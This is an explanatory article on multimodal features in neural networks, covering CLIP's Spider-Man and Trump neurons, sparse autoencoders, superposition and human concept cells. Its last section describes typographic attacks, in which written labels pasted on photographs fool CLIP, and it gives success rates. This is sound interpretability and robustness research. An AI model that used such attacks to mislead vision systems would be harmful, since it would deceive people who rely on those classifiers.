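# Multimodal concept features: units in neural networks that respond alike to text and images

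## How a unit can respond to both words and pictures

OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* reports that a neuron in CLIP, an image model the company released in 2021, becomes active for a photograph of someone dressed as Spider-Man, a comic-book drawing of the character and a picture of the word "spider". The three images share a subject but have little in common as patterns of pixels.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, have since looked for such units in several kinds of model. A modality is the form in which content reaches a model, here text or images. A cross-modal feature is a unit that becomes active for the same concept in both. Part of the interest is practical, because someone who has used text to find a model's unit for explosives, for example, will want to know whether that unit also becomes active when instructions for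 making them arrive as a photograph.

### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron, a single unit of a layer, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so its activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or 0.666. A second neuron in the same layer has only negative weights, so its sum is negative and its activation is zero.

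The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for one property or concept. If the directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ stand for different concepts and $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ measure how strongly each is present, the layer's activation vector is the sum $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \ldots$. A neuron that responds to a single concept is the special case in which the concept's direction runs along that neuron's axis.

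This is a hypothesis about networks, and its central term, "feature", is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" is too broad, and "any property that humans understand" excludes concepts that a network might have and people lack. They settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

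Whether features line up with neurons depends partly on the architecture. Applying a function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately makes the neuron axes special, which can encourage features to align with them during training. The main example of a part without special axes is the residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning, so researchers have to look for directions that correspond to features.

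### More concepts than neurons

A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent many more features than they have dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When features were usually present, the model kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

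When five features share two dimensions, with their directions arranged in a regular pentagon, they interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. It also produces a reading of −0.81 on each of the other two features, but a ReLU removes these negative values. The small false readings do little damage as long as features seldom occur together. If several occur at once, the readings add up and the network can no longer separate the concepts that are present from those that are not.

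Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. If the feature directions are not aligned with individual neurons, each neuron responds partly to many features. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and personal names. A model can also represent a concept for which nobody finds a neuron. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They guessed that the information was represented as a direction or in some more complicated form.

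### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along unknown directions, one needs a method to find them. The usual one since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features out of a large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following form on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$:

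$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make this quantity small, on average over many activation vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$$

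The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction long. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Each coordinate $f_i$ is called a latent, and the full set of $F$ directions is called the dictionary.

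A made-up case with two neurons and three latents shows the arithmetic. Let the decoder directions be (1, 0) for "bridge", (0.6, 0.8) for "fog" and (−1, 0) for "desert", let the matching encoder weights be (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0), and set all offsets to zero. A sentence about a bridge in fog produces the activation vector (5, 4). The encoder gives

- bridge: ReLU(5 − 3) = 2
- fog: ReLU(0 + 5) = 5
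- desert: ReLU(−5 + 0) = 0

and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4), an exact match. The first neuron's value of 5 was a mixture, 2 from the bridge and 3 from the fog, and the autoencoder has pulled the two apart. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the total cost is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7. Dropping the bridge would save 0.2 in penalty and add 4 in squared error, so the latent earns its place. A trained autoencoder would in fact settle slightly below 2 and 5, since a small shortfall costs less in error than it saves in penalty. A later variant, the Top-K autoencoder, avoids this shrinkage: it drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest latents.

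Latents seem to capture something that single neurons miss. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of latents from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, and for 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Unlike neurons, though, latents are part of an approximation to the model rather than the model itself. Researchers choose the dictionary size $F$, and Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own latent. So a search may find no cross-modal latent for a concept because the dictionary was too small, even if the model does represent that concept across text and images.

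### CLIP and image-reading language models

Most of the evidence on cross-modal features comes from two architectures, and they bring text and images together at different places.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a single vector, or embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. The training task was to work out which text belonged to which image. In a batch of *N* pairs there are *N* correct pairings and *N*² − *N* wrong ones, and with their batch size of 32,768 that makes over a billion wrong ones. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of text $j$, both scaled to length 1, and $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ for their cosine similarity. The contrastive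 loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text $i$. The loss falls as both approach 1. The model also learns the temperature $\tau$, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

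The formula compares similarities and sets no target for any one of them. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with one wrong caption. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the right caption gets a probability of 0.81. At 0.01, the lowest temperature Radford and colleagues allowed, the probability rises above 0.9999. Training can therefore succeed while an image and its caption still point in quite different directions.

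CLIP's image and text encoders share no neurons, and only their final embeddings are in a common space. The Spider-Man neuron is in the image encoder, which receives the word "spider" as pixels rather than as text tokens (the words or word fragments that language models take as input).

*Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a language model that reads images. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. An adapter then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for its own tokens, and the language model processes the converted patches and the text tokens as one sequence. A picture typically becomes between 576 and more than 4,000 visual tokens, often far more tokens than the written question contains.

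The adapter can be as simple as a single matrix, as in LLaVA, an early open model of this type. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it as $H = W Z$, where $Z$ holds the outputs of CLIP's image encoder and $H$ holds vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. Other designs compress the patches into fewer vectors, or feed image information into the language model through extra attention layers.

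Here the same neurons handle both kinds of input, so one unit can respond to both a text token and a patch of a photograph. How it came to do so depends on which weights training changed. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and the language model frozen. Any unit of the language model that responds to pictures after this stage already existed from training on text. In a second stage they updated the language model too, so it may have learned some of its later responses to images during that stage.

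Freezing the language model throughout training removes that ambiguity, and it works even at very large scale. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an existing image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only an adapter with 50 million parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, the combined system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. Weights trained only on text can evidently use visual input, although these scores don't show which units are involved.

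### Three things called "text and images"

Claims that a unit responds to "text and images" can refer to three different comparisons.

In an image encoder, researchers can compare the response to a word drawn as pixels with the response to a photograph of the thing it names. A unit may respond to the shape of the letters, however, and a good experiment has to rule this out. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, drew about 1,500 words on 96 photographs that contained no other writing. They took the encoder's response to each image and subtracted its response to the same photograph with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. They then tested, for instance, whether the resulting vector for "torch" was nearer to "flashlight", which shares its meaning, or to "touch", which shares most of its spelling. In DINOv3-7B, a model trained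 on images without captions, the capital was among the ten nearest words for 60% of country names. For words like "torch", the synonym was in the top ten in only 10% of cases, compared with 62% for the look-alike. The vectors thus reflect both meaning and spelling, and researchers using a looser test could have mistaken one for the other.

In a language model that accepts images, researchers can compare a unit's responses to text tokens and to images. Spelling matters less here, since "torch" and "touch" arrive as different tokens with no visible letters. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found it using only text, but it also became active for pictures of the bridge. Such a model can also take in a rendered word through its image encoder, so a thorough study would use text tokens, rendered words and photographs.

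The remaining comparison tests whether a unit for faces responds to a face that exists only in the arrangement of symbols. A person can type a face out of brackets and hyphens, or write code that draws one when run. In both cases, the model receives only text tokens.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. CLIP's image encoder can link the written word "spider" to Spider-Man without any unit that accepts text tokens. A language model can link the token "face" to photographs of faces and still fail to recognise a face in drawing code. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this last limitation. It compared a language model's internal vectors for drawing code with the vectors that DINOv2, an image-only encoder, produced for the finished drawings. A version of the language model with added visual training matched DINOv2's vectors no better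 than the text-only version did.

### Tests for a claimed cross-modal feature

A few striking examples can suggest that a unit stands for a concept, but establishing this requires more tests, each covering both text and images.

A feature is specific if its concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activating texts per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored well and weak ones scored lower, so claims that depend on weak activations should be treated with caution. Images may need a stricter check than text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained one dictionary on both image patches and text tokens inside the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL. At one layer, its features averaged 0.869 for text and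 0.492 for images on a score of how closely each feature keeps to a single concept. One feature for park benches also responded to the grass around them.

Sensitivity, conversely, is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. Researchers often neglect it because they usually look at the inputs that activate a feature most, which cannot include the ones it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a given latent, had it write ten similar ones and counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent. Among 1,347 latents that looked clearly interpretable, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. One known cause is that a specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because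 algebra has its own latent. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. This matters for cross-modal claims because a latent may respond to nearly every mention of a bridge but only a few photographs of one, and looking only at the images that activate it most would not reveal the failures.

A unit can pass both tests and still play no part in what the model does, so researchers also intervene. They steer a feature by raising or lowering its activation during a run and watching how the output changes, or remove it by setting its activation to zero. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier in which removing a single unit for snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Raising a feature while the model processes text shows that the feature influences text. To show that the model also uses it for pictures, researchers have to suppress it while the model processes a picture and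 check whether the answer gets worse.

Mere association is the hardest explanation to rule out. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to ordinary spiders, and CLIP's "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs. Each neuron may represent a single concept or a bundle of things that tend to appear together on the internet. A unit that responds to such a bundle can look cross-modal without representing a single concept, because captions, signs and photographs about one subject occur together.

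The remedy is to test near misses. Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature that responded to a misspelled variable name in computer code. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It did respond to division by zero, so "errors in code" described it better than "misspellings in code". A similar test for a Spider-Man unit would use photographs of tarantulas, other superheroes and people in red and blue clothes, along with the rendered words "spider" and "spider-man" and a few words spelled like them. The photographs should contain no writing, since a comic-book cover with the title on it tests the picture and the word at once.

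## From concept cells in the brain to neurons in CLIP, 2005 to 2021

The search for units that respond to both pictures and words began in neuroscience. In 2005, a team recording from the brains of epilepsy patients reported neurons that responded to photographs of one celebrity, a drawing of her and her written name. When OpenAI researchers found similar behaviour in CLIP, they presented it as the artificial counterpart of that result.

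### Single neurons in epilepsy patients

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons can help some of these patients by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate it, surgeons implant thin probes in the suspected areas and monitor the patient for days or weeks. Wires 40 micrometres thick stick out from the tip of each probe and pick up electrical pulses, or spikes, from nearby neurons, as *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains. While the doctors wait for seizures, patients can take part in experiments.

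In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight such patients. Their wires ended in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is central to memory. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, each shown six times for one second. The team quickly identified which pictures had produced a response, then showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object in them.

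Over 21 sessions, the team recorded 993 units. In such recordings, a unit is a stream of spikes with a similar shape. Of these units, 343 were single neurons and 650 were mixtures of several neurons that the researchers could not separate. In total, 132 units responded to at least one picture. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the average baseline by five standard deviations. On average, a responsive unit responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

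One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and to none of the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name, but not to pictures of other people as Catwoman. A unit in a third patient's hippocampus responded to the Sydney Opera House and to the words "Sydney Opera". It also responded to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House, so its activity matched what the patient believed the picture showed.

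To test whether a unit responded to a subject rather than to a few particular pictures, the team ranked all the pictures by the number of spikes each produced and calculated the area under the ROC curve. For Aniston, this is the probability that a random picture of her produces more spikes than a random picture of something else, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every picture of her ranks above all the others. The Aniston neuron scored 1.00. A unit counted as invariant if its score beat the scores for 99 random groups of the same number of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, including 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods.

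There was much less evidence that these units also respond to words. The team showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a person and to that person's name but to no other name. These names were also visual input, shown as letters on a screen, much as a rendered word is visual input to CLIP's image encoder.

### Spoken names and the grandmother cell

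Quian Quiroga's follow-up, *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), added spoken names. According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, the team recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients, who saw three pictures of each subject, read its name and heard it spoken. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the descriptions of two of them. One, in the hippocampus, responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms and to nothing else in the experiment.

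A voice shares no visual features with a photograph, so these responses are better evidence for an abstract representation than the written names were. Experience can also create such responses quickly. Five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had first met a day or two earlier.

Some press coverage presented these results as proof of "grandmother cells". The biologist Jerry Lettvin had invented the grandmother cell, a single neuron that is active only when you see or think of your grandmother, to ridicule simple theories of how the brain stores information. Quian Quiroga rejects the idea of one neuron per concept. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons. If only one of them stood for Jennifer Aniston, a team recording 993 units would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. According to a statistical estimate in the 2014 review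 by Rey and colleagues, which Quian Quiroga co-wrote, fewer than a million neurons respond to a given concept, and a given neuron responds to 50 to 150 concepts.

These estimates are upper bounds. Experimenters choose pictures of people and things that matter to the patient, which makes responses more likely. They also show only about 100 pictures in half an hour, so they are likely to miss neurons that respond to very few things.

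The same shortage of pictures makes it impossible to show that a neuron responds to only one concept. Several neurons responded to two closely related concepts. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, and a neuron for the *Star Wars* character Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda. In Quian Quiroga's account, a group of neurons represents each concept, and groups for related concepts overlap. He calls these neurons concept cells and argues that they help form memories by linking concepts.

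There is good evidence that concept cells serve memory more than vision. Patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures. The cells also become active when people imagine or recall something without seeing it. When experimenters flash a picture so briefly that the patient only sometimes recognises it, the cells respond only when the patient recognises it.

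### Recent evidence on how concept cells work

Researchers still disagree about whether a concept cell is simply on or off. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* describes the alternative, a response that varies continuously with meaning. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) looked for such gradations by showing each picture or name 30 times instead of six, to get enough data to compare responses. They found 47 cases in which a unit responded to a particular person, such as the actor Jackie Chan. In 77% of these cases, the unit responded across different pictures. In 28%, it did so and also responded to both the written and the spoken name.

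The team then took pairs of stimuli for the same identity that had both produced a response, and tested whether the two responses differed.

| Pair of stimuli | Strength differed | Timing differed |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Responses to two pictures were mostly indistinguishable, which favours the on-off view. Responses to a picture and a name differed more often, probably because pictures and names reach the medial temporal lobe from different parts of the cortex. Even cells that respond to both therefore carry some information about the modality.

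Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found that a similar share of cells responded to written names in a larger study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,433 neurons, 314 of which responded to exactly one picture. Of those 314, 86 (27%) also responded to the matching written name. So most neurons that are highly selective for a picture do not respond to its name, at least by the criteria these studies used.

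Some of those picture responses may have a simpler explanation. *Feature based encoding of face identity by single neurons* analysed 3,581 neurons from 19 patients and argued that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces with shared visual features, rather than to people with related meanings. A neuron could then respond to several photographs of one actress because they all show similar features. This weakens claims that rest on photographs of faces alone, but it cannot explain responses to a written or spoken name, or the cells reported in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*. One neuron in the amygdala responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the word "banana". Another, in a part of the brain that processes smells, responded to liquorice in all three forms and also to the smell of anise, which is often an ingredient of liquorice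 sweets.

### How OpenAI's researchers studied CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) could examine CLIP far more thoroughly than anyone can examine a brain, because they had access to every neuron and could show each one millions of images. They focused on CLIP's image encoder, mainly the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized convolutional version. This layer has about 2,560 neurons, each a detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

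Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found CLIP's Spider-Man neuron by looking at dataset examples, the images from a large collection that activate a neuron most strongly. The team compared it with the Halle Berry neuron found in a human brain, because both responded to photographs, drawings and written names. A person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image model, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

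Dataset examples do not show which part of an image activates a neuron, so the team also used feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the neuron's activation. The researchers sometimes learned new facts from the results. For example, for a neuron that responded to South Africa, the procedure produced the word "Imbewu", which they then learned was the name of a South African television drama.

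Feature visualization works poorly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the result may be a jumble or may show only one kind. The team's solution was to steer the procedure towards a theme, such as faces or text. They first trained a simple classifier, with weights $w$, to tell images of that theme from ordinary images, using the activations in one of CLIP's lower layers. They then searched for the image $x$ that maximized

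$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\left(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the lower layer, and $f$ is the rest of the computation up to the neuron, so the first term is the neuron's activation. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists. The second term rewards patterns that belong to the theme, but the gradient $\nabla f$ gives little weight to those that have little effect on the neuron. Without the gradient, the procedure could draw a face unrelated to the neuron.

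To test responses to text, the team drew English words as images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. A neuron for yellow responded to the colour and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Another responded to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", which have little spelling in common. The team found no case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, although Arabic and Chinese script did activate neurons for the relevant geographic regions.

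Looking only at strong activations could be misleading, so the team also labelled images by hand across the neuron's whole range of activation. They divided the range into equal intervals, took a fixed number of images from each and sorted them into categories without seeing how strongly each image had activated the neuron. These labels show how specific the neuron is at each level of activation. They are much less useful for measuring sensitivity, because the relevant images that a neuron misses fall near zero, where irrelevant images vastly outnumber them.

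### What the neurons respond to

The team classified a random sample of 50 neurons from this layer. They judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, with separate meanings that were each understandable, and the remaining 6% were unexplained. These figures depend on human judgement and a small sample, but they show that the Spider-Man neuron was not an isolated case. Other neurons responded to holidays, brands, religions, art styles, emotions or the number of similar objects in a picture.

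Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to him. Such activations would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, but CLIP's activations have much thicker tails. Weaker activations are far more common, and many came from images of other subjects.

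The team searched the internet for photographs of well-known people speaking at a microphone and compared the neuron's typical activation for each person. Trump's photographs produced the strongest response, and those of associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon produced weaker ones. For pictures connected with black or gay rights, the neuron's value before the ReLU was generally between three and six standard deviations below zero. The team described the neuron as representing a range of associations, with Trump the strongest.

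The Trump neuron's activation varied gradually with how closely a person was associated with Trump. Some concept cells in the brain also respond to associated people, but Rey and colleagues found in 2020 that the cells' responses were close to all or nothing. This difference may come partly from the methods, since the brain studies tested perhaps a hundred pictures at a time and counted only responses above a high threshold.

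In neurons for places, the meaning of an activation can change with its strength. One neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but the images that activated it at medium strength mostly showed people of African descent. The team suggested that a person's ethnicity is weak evidence about the region but appears in many images, while a flag is strong evidence but appears rarely. Labelling this neuron from its top images alone would miss what it usually responds to.

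The team estimated that about 4% of the neurons were regional, or up to 8% under a looser definition. They based this on responses to words rendered as images. For 64 neurons, the five words that produced the strongest activation were all geographical. Others responded to words with regional associations, such as "hockey" for Canada. Many regional neurons also responded to the right part of an unlabelled world map. A general neuron often stayed inactive when a more specific one applied. For example, the neuron for the United States usually did not respond to the names of American cities, while a West Coast neuron did. As with dictionary latents, the model may still represent a concept when the general unit does not respond.

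### How CLIP uses them

To measure how much information the neurons carry, the team trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using an average of only three neurons per category. The right category was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of the images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. This is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few inputs. The classifier's weights also roughly followed ImageNet's hierarchy of animals and objects, which CLIP had never been given. For example, the same neurons for birds or dogs contributed to many species or breeds.

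The classifier shows that the information is available in these neurons, but CLIP itself might not use it. To study CLIP's own matching of images and captions, the team simplified the score between an image and a text to

$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{x_{\mathrm{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\mathrm{text}}}{\lVert x_{\mathrm{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\mathrm{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\mathrm{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\mathrm{text}}$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a matrix that connects the two. For a given caption, $W x_{\mathrm{text}}$ contains one weight for each image neuron, so researchers can see which neurons raise the score.

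They applied the formula to sentences such as "I feel bored". CLIP has fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions, so it combines them. "Bored" used neurons for relaxed and grumpy expressions, and "jealous" used neurons for success and grumpiness. Because the formula is only an approximation, the team checked it by giving CLIP a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the most important neuron for an emotion. This raised the score for the matching word, which is direct evidence that the neurons influence which caption CLIP matches to an image. The test does not show how much CLIP depends on these neurons for a real photograph.

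The responses to rendered words also affect CLIP's decisions: someone can change its classification of an object by sticking a written label on it.

### Why captions might produce such neurons

Goh and colleagues traced these abstract features to the text in CLIP's training data. Captions on the internet depend on cultural knowledge. Captioning a photograph of a match requires recognising the sport and perhaps the players, and a caption for a politician's speech may mention what the politician is known for.

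Models trained on text learn features for broad topics of this kind, and CLIP's training rewards the image and text encoders for agreeing. They could agree if the text encoder lost its abstract features or if the image encoder developed visual counterparts. A comic-book drawing and a photograph of a man in costume may both have "Spider-Man" in their captions, so the image encoder does better if its representations of the two pictures have something in common. The team called this effect of language on vision "inverse grounding". Researchers usually hope that images will tie language models more closely to the physical world, but here language made a vision model more abstract.

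An experimental version of CLIP that learned to predict the text of the caption, instead of picking the right caption from a batch, had similar features. This supports the emphasis on captions rather than on the particular contrastive loss, but it does not show that captions are necessary. Gjølbye and colleagues later found that DINOv3-7B, which was trained on images alone, links some written words by meaning.

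It also does not explain why a concept should end up in a single neuron, since an encoder can match its captions equally well with a direction spread across many neurons. Feucht and Bau note that the paper leaves implicit exactly why the neurons emerge. They also question the comparison with the brain, because CLIP's training objective requires it to connect images with high-level meanings, which makes abstract features less surprising in CLIP than in the hippocampus. The evidence from the brain is also disputed. Feucht and Bau report that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 study, now has doubts about this line of work.

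### The limits of single neurons

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people CLIP recognises have no dedicated neuron. The model represents them with combinations of neurons, and the Trump neuron, for instance, helps to represent Mike Pence. Places can be even harder to trace to neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement, CLIP could sometimes identify San Francisco and even the neighbourhood where a photograph was taken, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and could not break this ability down into neurons for simpler concepts such as "California" and "city".

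Some neurons responded to concepts that had little in common except their spelling. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The team called these neurons "conjoined" and suggested that they might be left over from an early stage of training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. They might also result from superposition or coincidence.

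Other combinations reflected associations in the training data, some of them offensive. The team found a neuron that linked terrorism with Islam, and another that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. For these reasons they avoided the term "concept neurons", which they thought would lead people to read too much into the results. They preferred to think of the neurons as visual versions of topic features, which activate for a range of related subjects. This is a weaker claim than the comparison with the Halle Berry neuron suggests, and it fits their measurements better.

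Later work found polysemantic neurons to be much more common than the sample of 50 had suggested. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. They measured how each neuron changes the final image embedding through the attention layers that follow it, rather than only what activates the neuron. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's shared image-text space could approximate that effect. When they broke these directions down into text descriptions, they found that individual neurons combined several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. They used these accidental combinations to generate images that CLIP misclassified.

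Their results are not directly comparable with the earlier 18%, because the architecture, layers and test were all different. But like the missing San Francisco neuron, they suggest that a catalogue of neurons is a poor guide to what a model represents. Sparse autoencoders offered a way to avoid this problem.

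## Whether CLIP reads a word's meaning or its spelling, from 2021

If a neuron in CLIP's image encoder responds to both a photograph of a spider and the rendered word "spider", the encoder may be identifying the word and representing it much as it represents the animal. Or it may have learned only that this string of letters goes with certain pictures and captions, in which case the neuron depends on the spelling.

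If CLIP responds to a word's meaning, it should represent "torch" as closer to "flashlight" than to "touch", and a rendered word should match text-free photographs of what it names. If CLIP responds to spelling, "torch" should be closer to "touch", CLIP should read nonsense strings about as well as real words, and removing its ability to read should do little harm to its recognition of objects. The same encoder could respond to meaning in some layers or neurons and to spelling in others.

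### Typographic attacks

The early evidence came from CLIP misclassifying a photograph of a meerkat. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" on the photograph eight times, CLIP classified it as an iPod with a probability of 95.5% and as a meerkat with a probability of 0.2%. In a typographic attack like this, someone adds a misleading word to an object or image so that the model names the word instead of the object. OpenAI pointed out that pen and paper are enough to carry out such an attack.

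The team tested such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placing the text at the same eight positions in each and covering 7 to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made CLIP choose "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs. "Shark" made it choose "great white shark" for 62.2%, "meow" made it choose "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and a string of dollar signs made it choose "piggy bank" for 36.4%.

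A shared neuron would explain these errors. The score for a class is roughly a weighted sum of neuron activations, so it depends on how active each neuron is and not on what activated it. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives a dog neuron an activation of 3 and the finance neuron 0, and that the classes "dog" and "piggy bank" each depend on one of these neurons with a weight of 1. "Dog" wins 3 to 0. If adding dollar signs raises the finance neuron to 8, "piggy bank" wins 8 to 3. A real piggy bank could also have raised the finance neuron to 8, and the later steps of the calculation would treat that activation the same way.

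However, CLIP could make this error without such a neuron. CLIP usually classifies an image by comparing its embedding with text embeddings of the class names. Many captions in its training data repeat the text in the image, so CLIP could have learned to match the letters "iPod" in a picture with the label "iPod" without connecting either to what the device looks like.

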